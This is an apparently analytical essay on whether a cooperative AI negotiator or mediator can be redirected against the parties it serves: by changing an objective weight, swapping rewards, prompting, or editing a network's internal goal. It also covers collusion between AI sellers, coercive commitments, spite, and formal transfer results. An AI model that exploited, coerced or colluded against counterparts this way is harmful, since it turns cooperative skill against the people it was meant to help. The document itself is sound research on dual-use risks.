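# Redirecting a cooperative AI planner's models of other parties to adversarial goals

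## What a cooperative planner contains and what redirecting it means

A cooperative AI planner helps several parties reach an agreement. It predicts how each party will respond to the proposals it could make, then picks the one with the best predicted outcome for everyone involved. Mediation tools, automated negotiators and game-playing agents that work alongside people can all work this way. The same predictions can also be used against a party. For example, a mediator can use an estimate of the lowest price a seller will accept to keep talks from breaking down, but a buyer can use it to avoid paying more than that price.

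Redirection, which some researchers call retargeting, means making a system trained for one objective pursue another while reusing what it learned. Redirecting a cooperative planner against the parties it used to serve requires three things, each of which can fail separately: its predictions must stay accurate, its method of finding good plans must keep working, and the system must actually pursue the new goal.

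The issue has some practical importance because people are already designing such systems for real disputes. In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published its *defense favoured coordination design sketches*, which describe AI delegates that would negotiate for people through a neutral mediation system and return with a proposal. Forethought also warns there that coordination technology is dual use and could help bad actors as much as good ones, or more. Dafoe and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that understanding others is often essential for cooperation but equally useful for coercion, because it reveals a target's weaknesses. They asked whether developers could improve AI's ability to cooperate without also improving its ability to coerce, and suspected that this would be hard.

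One response is to favour skills that robustly raise social welfare over those that are dangerously dual-use, as Clifton and Martin (2022) proposed in the seminar talk *New Directions in Cooperative AI*. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes up the same aim in discussing theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want or intend. Its candidates for safer progress include trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations, all of which make honesty easier to check rather than improving models of other people.

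If a planner restricted to cooperative objectives were unable to plan against anyone, a developer could distribute a very capable mediator without worrying much about who receives it. But if changing one number is enough to undo the restriction, the protection depends on who can change that number.

### Counterpart model, search and objective

The simplest design for a cooperative planner has three parts. A counterpart model predicts how another party will respond to each thing the planner might do. An objective scores the predicted outcomes. Search generates candidate actions or plans and compares their scores. Game-playing research calls the counterpart model an "opponent model", often even when the other player is a partner.

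Engineers who build automated negotiators have long used a similar division. Baarslag and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as the BOA architecture, which separates bidding strategy, opponent model and acceptance condition. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) presents a BOA agent whose goal combines its own utility with social welfare. The agent needs its opponent model to estimate what the others get from a bid, so that it can add up everyone's benefit. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent built for competition that also estimates what the other side would get from a bid, but uses the estimate to decide when to concede. This suggests that the opponent model has much the same job in both agents, although they were separate projects and the resemblance does not prove that either model would work in the other agent.

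Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a cooperative planner from learned parts. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players carry onions to a pot and serve the soup, and each soup earns both players 20 points. They recorded about 16 games between humans for each kitchen layout and trained a network to imitate the players. They then treated this imitation as part of the game environment and used reinforcement learning to train a policy that worked well with it. When paired with a separately trained stand-in for a human, the resulting agents did much better than agents that had practised only with copies of themselves did. They also did better with real human partners, but by a smaller margin. In two layouts, the team also tried an explicit search algorithm, which did well only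 when it had the exact model of its partner.

Carroll and colleagues explain why cooperative agents need a model of real people. In a zero-sum game, an agent can assume a perfect opponent and lose nothing if the opponent makes mistakes. In their illustration, such an agent expects 3 points, and a human mistake gives it 7. When both players share one payoff, an agent that assumes a perfect partner expects 8 points, and a human mistake leaves it with 1. Cooperative training therefore gives developers a strong reason to build accurate models of fallible people. A competitive agent doesn't need such a model, but it could use one to exploit mistakes.

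### The objective weight

A single number can describe how much a planner's objective favours the other party. Call the planner's action *a* and the other party's response *r*. The planner chooses the *a* that maximises

E[ own payoff(*a*, *r*) + λ × other's payoff(*a*, *r*) ], with *r* drawn from the counterpart model's prediction given *a*.

E is the expected value, the average over possible responses weighted by their predicted probability. The objective weight λ is 1 for a fully cooperative planner, 0 for a self-interested one and −1 for a strictly competitive one, which maximises the gap between its own payoff and the other's. Economists have used nearly the same formula to describe people. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) traces one version to Ledyard in 1994, who took a person's own payoff and added the sum of everyone else's payoffs multiplied by that person's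 level of altruism. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) allows negative weights, calling a positive weight "partial altruism" and a negative one "partial spite". In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), Liao, Tomlin and Klein applied the formula to negotiating language models, with λ anywhere from −1 to 1.

An invented example shows how much effect this number can have on its own. A planner and another party have ten units to split. The planner offers some of them and keeps the rest, but if the other party refuses, both get nothing. The second column below is the planner's entire model of the other party, and the other columns give the expected score of each offer.

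| Units offered | Predicted chance of acceptance | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | **9.50** | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 9.00 | **5.40** | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 4.20 | **2.40** |
| 2 | 0.35 | 3.50 | 2.80 | 2.10 |

At λ = 1 every accepted deal is worth 10, so only the chance of agreement matters and the planner offers 5. At λ = 0 it offers 4, because keeping 6 units with a 0.90 chance gives 5.4. At λ = −1 it offers 3, because a 4-unit lead with a 0.60 chance gives 2.4. The best offer drops from 5 to 4 once λ falls below about 0.57, and from 4 to 3 below about −0.67. The four predicted probabilities and the procedure for comparing offers stay the same throughout.

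The example assumes that the predictions are right even for offers a cooperative planner would rarely make. If the counterpart model came only from that planner's own past deals, it would rest on many offers of 5 and few or none of 3. Coverage is how well the data behind a counterpart model represent the situations a new objective leads to. Suppose the true chance of acceptance at 3 is 0.40. The competitive planner still expects 2.4 but gets 1.6 on average, less than the 1.8 it would have averaged by offering 4. Responses to threats and lies are even harder to predict, because these actions would be new rows in the table and the planner might have no data on them.

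### Own gain and the other party's loss

The word "adversarial" can cover two different aims. In the example, moving from λ = 1 to λ = 0 cuts the other party's expected payoff from 4.75 to 3.6, only because the planner now seeks a higher payoff for itself. Most people would regard this as ordinary bargaining. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) explains that an agent with an estimate of the chance of acceptance can look for the bid it ranks highest among those the other side would still accept.

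The further change to λ = −1 is stranger because the planner gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the other party's. Its expected payoff falls from 5.4 to 4.2, while the other party's falls from 3.6 to 1.8. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. They distinguish it from punishment for practical reasons such as deterring future harm. They also suggest that training could accidentally select for spite, for instance when developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to the others. In a two-player game, rewarding the margin over the other player amounts to setting λ to −1.

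Even the strictly competitive planner aims for a deal, because it would lose its lead if the other party refused. A planner whose only goal was the other party's loss would offer nothing and accept the lack of a deal. Many harmful uses, including fraud and price gouging, require only self-interest and a willingness to use methods the other party would object to.

### What someone could reuse, and by which route

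Someone redirecting a planner could keep only the counterpart model and attach it to a new system, keep only the search, or keep the whole trained policy, meaning the learned mapping from situations to actions. An explicit search algorithm has no cooperative content to remove, but whether search that a network has learned is equally general is more contested. A trained policy is the least convenient to redirect, because the old objective has shaped all of its outputs and it contains no λ to edit. Of the Overcooked agents, the one that uses explicit search could be redirected by changing the reward and running the search again. The reinforcement-learning policy would need more training, although that training could use the same model of the human.

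The most direct way to redirect a planner is a reward swap, which replaces the objective and leaves the model of the other parties unchanged. It requires access to the objective and enough computation to find new plans. With a system that follows instructions, a user can describe a different goal in words, which takes almost no effort if the system complies. Fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model on a comparatively small amount of data or reward, changes the model's weights. It can redirect systems that have no separate objective to edit, but it may damage the predictions that made them worth redirecting.

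In *ASTRA*, Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025) built a negotiator that adjusts its own objective as it negotiates. A language model infers the partner's preferences, a linear-programming solver searches for good offers, and further steps estimate how acceptable each offer is and choose a bargaining tactic. Their λ runs opposite to the one above, with 1 meaning self-interest. On the scale where 1 is fully cooperative, the agent gave the partner's score a weight of about 0.1 when the partner was getting greedier, 0.5 when the partner was neutral and 0.7 when the partner was generous. It kept using the preferences it had inferred throughout. The permitted range stops at self-interest, but the same formula with their λ set to 2 would be strictly competitive. The agent's tactics changed along with the weight, so its good results in simulated negotiations cannot be credited to the weight alone.

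Whether a planner can plan against someone is also a separate question from whether it will. An explicit planner like the one in the ten-unit example maximises whatever objective it is given, so it won't refuse an adversarial one. Language models usually go through safety training, which makes them refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. Such a model might be able to plan against someone but refuse to, or it might comply but plan badly. A failed attempt at redirection is therefore hard to interpret unless the experiment can distinguish a refusal from a poor plan.

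### Language models have no labelled parts

A language model is a single network that produces text. It may predict other people's responses, compare options and pursue something like an objective, but it has no labelled component for any of these functions. Engineers can add such components from outside, as Kwon and colleagues did. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) does something similar, but only for the counterpart model. A language model reads what the other party says and records which issue or option it concerns and whether the speaker favours or opposes it. The system then converts this record into probabilities over the speaker's preferences. The method assumes that people's statements are broadly truthful. That seems reasonable when they are talking to a mediator, but people who suspect that they face an adversary have good reason to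 mislead the system.

Good predictions may not lead to good plans without added components. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiate car purchases over ten terms, including price, delivery time and warranty. In some conditions they gave one or both sides a ranked summary of what the other side valued, with 100 negotiations per condition. The models' written reasoning suggests that informed buyers had identified the seller's priorities with an accuracy above roughly 0.7 by the midpoint, and that sellers took longer to reach that level.

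The information did little to help whichever side held it. When only the seller had it, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors and could be noise, but there is no sign of a gain. Final prices followed the first price mentioned far more closely than either side's valuations. Cosentino and colleagues also required both sides to state a concession and a matching demand before each offer. Among fully informed pairs, this requirement did not bring deals closer to efficient ones, and it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

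At face value, this system has a serviceable model of its counterpart but does very little search, so an attacker who redirected it would get a well-informed but weak opponent. The team replicated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, but both models date from 2025 and newer ones may bargain better. Cosentino and colleagues interpret the result as a missing capability, but a trained habit of accommodating people could produce much the same scores. The same model made concessions when it played the seller and held back when it played the buyer, so at least some of its willingness to concede seems to come from the role in the prompt.

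## Arguments that learned search and cooperative skill can serve any goal

The car-buying experiments suggest that a good counterpart model may be of little use without search, so it matters whether search that developed under a cooperative objective would also serve an adversarial one. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made an influential argument that it could in two 2022 blog posts, though he wasn't writing about negotiation. He proposed redirection in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* as a way to give AI systems good goals, then explained the kind of search it would require in *What's General-Purpose Search*.

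### How search can accept any goal

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition leaves out gathering information, building models and carrying out plans, so it also leaves out the planner's model of other parties.

Wentworth argues that people usually plan by thinking about a few features of the plan, leaving the details until later and solving smaller problems along the way. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries looks for a free hour first, because that constraint rules out the most plans. They choose the shop later, because there is one near almost anywhere they might be. Some of his readers had taken "search" to mean generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which he calls "babble and prune", but he argues that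 people rarely plan that way.

Those smaller problems are also searches. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finding program can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same procedure with a different destination. A procedure that calls itself like this has to accept a new goal on every call, so it is already retargetable. A negotiating planner might similarly search for a question that would reveal the seller's deadline, and then for a delivery date that meets it. Both searches would help it find either a deal that suits everyone or the lowest price the seller would tolerate.

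Efficient search usually needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb for where to look first. If every goal needed its own heuristics, a general search would be impractical. The first of Wentworth's two answers is that a planner can generate heuristics as it goes by relaxing the problem: it ignores some constraints, solves the easier version and uses that solution as a guide. For example, the shortest path through a maze is a straight line if the planner ignores the walls, and the length of that line suggests which directions to try first in the real maze.

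He also answers that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most pairs of starting points and destinations on a road map. Finding the free hour first helps a busy person plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Wentworth attributes this to stable constraints in the environment, such as time, money and the laws of physics, which limit almost any plan made there. Planners can also store solutions to subproblems that keep coming up. For a negotiating planner, the other party's circumstances are part of the environment. If a seller can't deliver before March, that limits the plans of a friendly mediator and a hostile buyer alike.

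### Why training might produce it

None of this shows that a neural network would learn such a search, but Wentworth argues that it might, because training favours compact solutions. If a network can implement a policy with few of its parameters, the rest can vary freely, so more parameter settings implement that policy and training is more likely to find one. A network that faces many different problems also needs to be general. A few general pieces need fewer parameters than many specialised ones, and a single search procedure that handles its own subproblems needs especially few.

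One commenter rejected the step about compactness, arguing that training with weight decay, a common technique that penalises large parameter values, favours small parameters rather than short descriptions. The commenter added that if most parameters were free, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply. Another commenter replied that even a factor of 2 implies a great deal of freedom, and that the free directions might combine many parameters, so engineers couldn't simply delete the spare ones. This second commenter had some mathematics linking the solutions that training finds most easily to a smaller number of independent features, but hadn't yet shown that this amounts to compactness in Wentworth's sense.

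The same critic accepted the argument from subproblems, but only for recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. A transformer, the usual design for language models, runs through its layers once for each piece of text it produces, so it can't call an internal procedure an unlimited number of times. That limitation matters less for current models that write out long chains of reasoning, since each step can build on the text of earlier ones. Another commenter argued that agents often face new situations, where memorised responses fail and some ability to plan afresh is necessary. Wentworth said he had missed this argument.

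The argument therefore gives some reason to expect general search in systems with varied training, and much less reason to expect it in systems trained on a single task. A negotiator that has only ever divided ten units has little need for general search, while a general assistant that does many jobs, including mediating disputes, has much more.

### From aligning a system to redirecting it

Wentworth's alignment proposal assumes that the system has internal concepts close enough to human ones and that it contains a retargetable search. Given good enough tools for reading and editing the network, a developer would find the search and the concept that corresponds to the desired goal, then connect them. Wentworth clarified in the comments that this would change only the outermost goal. The search would still set its own subgoals.

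The procedure would work just as well for a bad goal. A planner trained to benefit everyone in a negotiation has to represent how well each outcome serves the seller. Someone with the same tools could direct the search toward outcomes that serve the seller badly, much as changing λ from 1 to −1 does in an explicit planner. The cooperative objective makes this easier, because a purely self-interested planner might never have learned to represent the seller's benefit in such detail.

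An attacker might also find it easier than a developer to choose a target. Wentworth acknowledges that his method leaves developers to pick the right goal, and he wouldn't trust it with a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. "Pay this seller as little as possible" is far simpler to specify than human values, and someone running a thousand negotiations can tolerate many failures. The attacker would still need access to the weights, along with tools that can locate both the search and the concept. Wentworth treated such tools as hypothetical.

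### Shortcuts that work for only one goal

Several commenters doubted that efficient search would stay general. One gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could in principle pursue any goal on the board but gets much of its speed from specialised ways of judging whether a position is likely to win. If its goal were instead to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has at one time, those judgements and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter expected specialisation to make a system many times more efficient than a general search.

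Another critic argued that a network can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so its success depends mostly on which plans it generates. Changing the rule that picks among them would do little if the generator never produced a plan suited to the new goal. In the earlier ten-unit example, a planner that had learned to generate only offers of 4 and 5 would never find the best offer at λ = −1, which is 3.

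Wentworth replied that relaxation can generate heuristics for new goals and that many existing heuristics would carry over. The critic answered that if a system's whole search serves one goal, training would not favor general heuristics and would fill the system with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth was instead picturing a search procedure that receives many different subgoals during ordinary use, so shortcuts for a single goal would often hinder it. The critic came to accept this design as plausible, but still expected real systems to depend more on tuning to their training tasks and less on search.

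A cooperative negotiator would probably have some shortcuts that are useful under either objective, such as working out which terms matter most to the other side or dropping offers it would certainly refuse. Other shortcuts, such as starting near an equal split or stopping as soon as both sides seem satisfied, would hold an adversarial planner back. How much that matters depends on the competition. The commenter who used Stockfish as an example worried that redirected systems would lose to rivals specialised for their goals, and another participant answered that a less efficient system might still do well enough if competition was mild. A mediator redirected against an ordinary seller usually has to outperform only a person or a simple bargaining program, so it could lose considerable efficiency and still succeed.

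### Whether there is a separate search at all

The critic who questioned where plans come from also doubted that important AI systems would contain anything recognisable as a retargetable search. The critic argued that the idea is a very specific claim about how intelligence works and that the evidence for it is weak. Wentworth gave the example of a colleague who had built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderated online debates and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, mostly without having done these jobs before. He thinks this suggests that people have a search process that others retarget all the time.

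The two also disagreed about whether someone who completely understood an adult's brain, and could edit it, would be able to redirect that person's search. The critic expected this to fail. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would pursue its goal so single-mindedly that it would be quite unlike a human. Accepting a wide range of tasks is weaker evidence of a redirectable search than it may appear, because overlapping habits could produce the same versatility without any single place to insert a goal.

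Researchers have since found more direct evidence of learned search in small networks that play games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the external search that the engine normally uses alongside it. The team selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. They replaced the network's internal activity for one square of the board with activity from a slightly altered position, to see how much the network's choice of move depended on that square.

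The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large influence on the network's choice of move. Replacing that square's activity in one of the middle layers had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares would cut it only to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, and it identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The network therefore does look ahead in such positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the finding to as many as seven moves and reported evidence that the network considers several possible sequences.

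The square of the opponent's reply was not as important. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that the reply may have been obvious in these puzzles. Their experiments therefore show much more about how the network plans its own moves than about how it models the other player. They also don't identify a place where someone could insert a different goal. The network was trained only to play chess well, so even if Wentworth's argument is right, there is little reason to expect it to have such a place.

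Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that a learned preference in the same network can override its look-ahead. In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at an intermediate layer but had ranked another move, usually a quieter one, above it by the final layer. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the late layers gave increasing weight to safe play, such as limiting the opponent's threats. When the researchers altered the network's activity to reduce that weight, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously got wrong and fail 129 it had previously solved.

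This may be the chess result most relevant to redirection. A cooperative planner could also work out an exploitative plan internally and then choose a gentler one. Someone with access to its activity might then be able to bring out the exploitative plan without retraining. But Sandmann and colleagues changed how cautiously the network played, and it still played to win. They didn't test whether its look-ahead would work for another purpose.

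Agents trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban provide evidence of a more flexible planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* found that an agent with no built-in planner had learned to form internal plans, and that changing those plans changed its behaviour. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a similar agent's plan to predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network marks the direction in which it will push a box from each square. It extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and cuts back any path that runs into an obstacle.

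The parts of the network that extend a path encode how each push moves a box, which is the same wherever the target is. This fits Wentworth's claim that search can rely on facts about the environment and leave the goal open. The network gets the target's location from the picture of the puzzle, so it can plan for targets in new places. But its range of goals is very narrow, and the experiments give no reason to think it could plan to trap a box in a corner.

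Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came closest to what Wentworth proposed in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. At one stage of the network, they found that 11 of the 128 groups of internal values tracked the cheese. Raising just one of 32,768 values often made the network ignore the real cheese and head for a location they chose.

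The control was only partial. The team measured it as a kind of average probability of taking each correct step towards the chosen square. In small mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one group and 0.695 when they edited all 11, and moving the cheese itself worked better than either. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target. The old training goal still influenced the network's behaviour after the edit, as critics of Wentworth's proposal would expect. A redirected mediator might have similar trouble with plans that differ greatly from the deals it practised.

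These experiments are strong evidence that trained networks do more than react in simple ways to the current situation. They fall far short of showing a general search with a replaceable goal, especially in language models, whose beliefs and goals may not be separable.

### Redirection through a prompt

A chatbot can be redirected even if language models are nothing but large collections of heuristics. A user can ask one to mediate a dispute and then, in another conversation, ask it to help the buyer get the lowest price. The goal is part of the input, as the position of the target is in Sokoban. This works because the models learned from text in which people pursue all sorts of goals, and developers then trained them to follow a wide variety of instructions.

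Developers can also put the search outside the model. They might have a language model write a hundred possible offers and use a separate scoring program to choose among them. Replacing the scoring program would redirect the system without changing the language model. The critic's point about generating plans still applies, though, because if all hundred offers are generous, the new program can only pick the least generous one.

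This makes redirection through instructions a much more immediate possibility than editing a network's internal goals. The model's willingness also matters more with instructions, because a chatbot can refuse them, whereas Wentworth's method would change the goal behind the refusal. A prompt can only use planning ability that the model already has.

### Cooperative skills that also help with coercion and collusion

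Researchers in cooperative AI have reached a similar conclusion without claiming anything about what networks contain. Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that understanding other people helps with coercion as well as cooperation. They saw the same problem with commitment, the ability to bind oneself to a promise or a threat.

Suppose a seller can make a machine part for 4 and a buyer values it at 10. They agree on a price of 7, which the buyer has to pay in advance. If the seller could take the money and deliver nothing, a cautious buyer would refuse and both would get 0. If the seller can make a binding promise to deliver, the buyer can safely pay, and each gains 3. But the seller could use the same ability to commit to refusing any price below 9.5. A buyer who believed this would gain 0.5 by paying and nothing by walking away, and the seller's gain would rise to 5.5.

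The threat works only if the seller has a good estimate of what the part is worth to the buyer. If the true value were 9, the buyer would walk away and both would get nothing. Commitment and a good model of the other party are therefore more useful for coercion together than separately. Dafoe and colleagues also observed that some coercion supports cooperation. People are more likely to keep agreements when others can punish violations, so a developer can't simply remove every ability that would help someone make a threat.

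Collusion is a different problem because the colluding parties are cooperating with each other. Two sellers who each make the part for 4 would normally undercut each other. If they can predict each other's prices and trust each other's promises, they may be able to keep the price at 9. The buyer would pay more even if each seller gave the other's payoff a weight of 1, as a fully cooperative planner does. A planner can therefore act against someone whose payoff its objective leaves out, even if it puts no negative weight on that payoff.

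In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) list three ways groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They also discuss how the ability to make credible commitments may help agents reach deals that benefit everyone, but may also make them better at threats and extortion. Improving every cooperative skill at once could reduce miscoordination but also make collusion easier.

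### Skills that may help cooperation more

Clifton and Martin's proposal is a form of differential progress, which means advancing safer abilities ahead of more dangerous ones. It assumes that some cooperative skills are less dual-use than others. One could compare two skills by measuring how much each improves a planner's results at λ = 1 and at λ = −1. An accurate estimate of the buyer's highest acceptable price would improve results considerably at both values.

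Confidential mediation looks better on this test. The buyer and seller could each give their limit to a mediator, who would reveal only whether the limits overlap and suggest a price. They could agree on 7 without the seller learning that the buyer would pay 10, so demanding 9.5 would still risk losing the deal. Both would still have some reason to misstate their limits. The mediator would also know both limits, and anyone who redirected it could use that information against either side, so control of the mediator becomes more important.

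Tools that verify claims also seem to favour cooperation, since an honest seller can use them to prove that the part works and a dishonest one can't. But a seller could also use them to show that a threat is binding, and cartel members could use them to check that nobody has secretly cut their price. These examples support Clifton and Martin's view that some skills are more dangerous than others, though it would take experiments to show how much they differ in practice.

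Differential progress would also hurt legitimate users. A mediator needs a good model of real people to work well with them, as the Overcooked agents do. A developer who held back improvements in modelling people would give attackers less to reuse, but would probably also build a worse mediator.

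## Formal results on when a counterpart model survives a change of objective

How much an attacker would gain from a better mediator depends on whether the mediator's predictions about people stay accurate once it starts working against them. Researchers in reinforcement learning and game theory have proved relevant results, although few had negotiation in mind.

A counterpart model survives a change of objective if it gives the true probability of every response to every action. The objective weight λ affects only how the planner values those responses, so changing λ can't make the probabilities wrong. The planner has to compare its options again, but it doesn't have to learn anything new about the other party, and the action that scores highest is the best one under the new objective. The same is true of longer negotiations if the model gives the right probabilities after every possible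 history.

This condition is demanding because the model has to be accurate about actions the planner has never taken, and the other party has to respond to the planner's actions regardless of the reasons behind them.

### Separating what will happen from what it is worth

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an agent can keep when its reward changes but its environment doesn't. They write the reward as

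reward = φ · *w*,

where φ is a list of features of what just happened and *w* is a list of how much each feature is worth. In a negotiation, φ could contain the planner's payoff and the other party's payoff, and *w* would be (1, λ). The total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and then following some fixed policy, splits in the same way:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w*.

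Each entry in ψ, the list of successor features, is the expected total of one feature from that point on, with later amounts discounted. A separate term, *w*, describes how the agent values these expected outcomes.

In the ten-unit example, the pair of expected payoffs ψ is (5.4, 3.6) for an offer of 4. Adding them gives the fully cooperative score of 9.0, and subtracting the second from the first gives the strictly competitive score of 1.8. For an offer of 3, ψ is (4.2, 1.8), so the scores are 6.0 and 2.4. Someone who had stored these pairs could turn the planner against the other party with one subtraction per offer.

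Longer negotiations are harder because ψ depends on the particular policy used for all later moves. A cooperative planner's ψ for a tough opening offer describes what happens if it makes that offer and then returns to its cooperative policy. Reweighting ψ gives the correct competitive score for that plan, but not for staying tough throughout. Successor features therefore mix the counterpart's behaviour with the planner's earlier policy, whereas an explicit counterpart model describes only the counterpart.

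When the reward changes, the agent first needs the new *w*, which an attacker can write down or estimate from examples. The agent can then rescore all its stored policies without further experience. In each situation, it can take the action that scores highest under any of them, a procedure that Barreto and colleagues call generalised policy improvement. If the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good under the new reward as every stored policy. The agent usually has to learn a new ψ, or search again with an explicit model, to find the best policy for the new reward.

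Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the shortcut can lose compared with the best policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × *d* + ε).

Here γ is the discount factor, φmax is the greatest length of the feature list, *d* is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights the agent has already trained on, and ε is the error in its stored values. Going from λ = 1 to λ = −1 gives *d* = 2. The ten-unit game has one round, so γ is 0, and the limit is about 27 even with exact stored values. The worst offer in the table loses only 2.4, so the guarantee rules out none of them. The actual loss is zero because there are no later moves for the old policy to get wrong. A more distant objective therefore weakens the guarantee but does not necessarily make reuse harder.

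Experiments in the same paper changed the reward quite drastically. In one, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects over 250 tasks. Each type of object had a value between −1 and 1 that changed between tasks, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies in a simpler way. In another experiment, a simulated arm practised reaching 4 of 12 targets and also got better at reaching the other 8. These results support the mathematics even when a reward changes sign, but the objects and targets couldn't respond to being treated differently.

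### Models that keep only what one objective needs

Reweighting requires the agent to have kept the two payoffs separate. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) explain why a well-designed agent might not do so. An agent with limited capacity can waste much of it predicting details that don't affect its plans. They propose that such an agent learn a model that gives the right values, even if the model is wrong about what will happen.

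The definition of value equivalence uses the Bellman update, a planning step that adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the agent's next situation. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same Bellman updates for all of them. When these sets are small, many false models are equivalent to the true one. Enlarging the sets rules out more of them until only the true model is left. In a world with 10 situations and 4 actions, for example, 4 sufficiently different policies and 10 sufficiently different value functions rule out every false model of what each action leads to.

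Suppose the planner can also let the other party choose how to divide the ten units. Some people take 5 and others take 8. At λ = 1 both outcomes are worth 10, so training a model only on cooperative value does not teach it to distinguish them. At λ = −1 the first is worth 0 and the second −6. Changing λ cannot recover that difference, because the model never learned which people take more.

Training on value can preserve the whole counterpart model. In the original ten-unit game, the planner sets the split, and the cooperative score of each offer is ten times its chance of acceptance, so dividing by ten recovers the model. Training loses important information only when the other party can respond in several ways that are equally good for the old objective but not for the new one.

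DeepMind's MuZero, which plays games by searching through simulated future moves, is the best-known system that learns this kind of model. Its training checks predictions of reward, value and policy but never directly checks the predicted next situation (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues (2023) found that the learned model generalised poorly when used to evaluate policies it hadn't encountered in training. This limited how much planning could improve on MuZero's existing policy.

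MuZero partly avoids the problem by using its learned policy to guide the search towards moves to which it assigns high probability, which are also the moves its model predicts best. If an attacker kept a policy learned for cooperation, it would keep steering the search towards cooperative moves. Without that policy, the search would spend more time where the model is least reliable. Jinke He and colleagues varied the policy and not the reward, so this is an inference from their results, but a new reward affects the model's accuracy mainly by requiring a new policy.

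This obstacle hardly applies to a counterpart model that predicts actions directly. The imitation model in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study learned to predict what people do, regardless of how many points their actions earned. A developer worried about redirection might therefore prefer a model trained on cooperative value alone. Grimm and colleagues found that such models can outperform conventional ones when capacity is limited, so this choice need not make the planner perform worse. However, it would make the planner harder to inspect, and it wouldn't stop an attacker from training a new model on records of the same conversations.

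### Predictions outside the data

Even a model that predicts actions directly has to learn them from somewhere. The standard result connecting its errors to the quality of plans is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002. In the version given in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), if a model's rewards are wrong by at most ρ and its predictions of what comes next are wrong by at most δ, then its estimate of any fixed policy's value is wrong by at most

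ρ/(1 − γ) + γ × δ × *V*/(2(1 − γ)),

where *V* is the largest possible total reward. A planner that picks the best policy according to the model can lose at most twice this amount, since the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

After a reward swap, the attacker knows the new reward exactly, so ρ is 0 and all the error comes from the counterpart model. Suppose the largest reward in one round is 1 and δ is 0.1, meaning every predicted chance of acceptance is within 5 percentage points of the truth. With γ = 0.9, roughly a ten-round horizon, the largest possible total is 10 and the error bound is 4.5. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100, but the error bound is 495. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) criticises the usual bounds for becoming vacuous in this way and derives a tighter one. Even so, small errors in the counterpart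 model matter much more in a long relationship than in a single deal.

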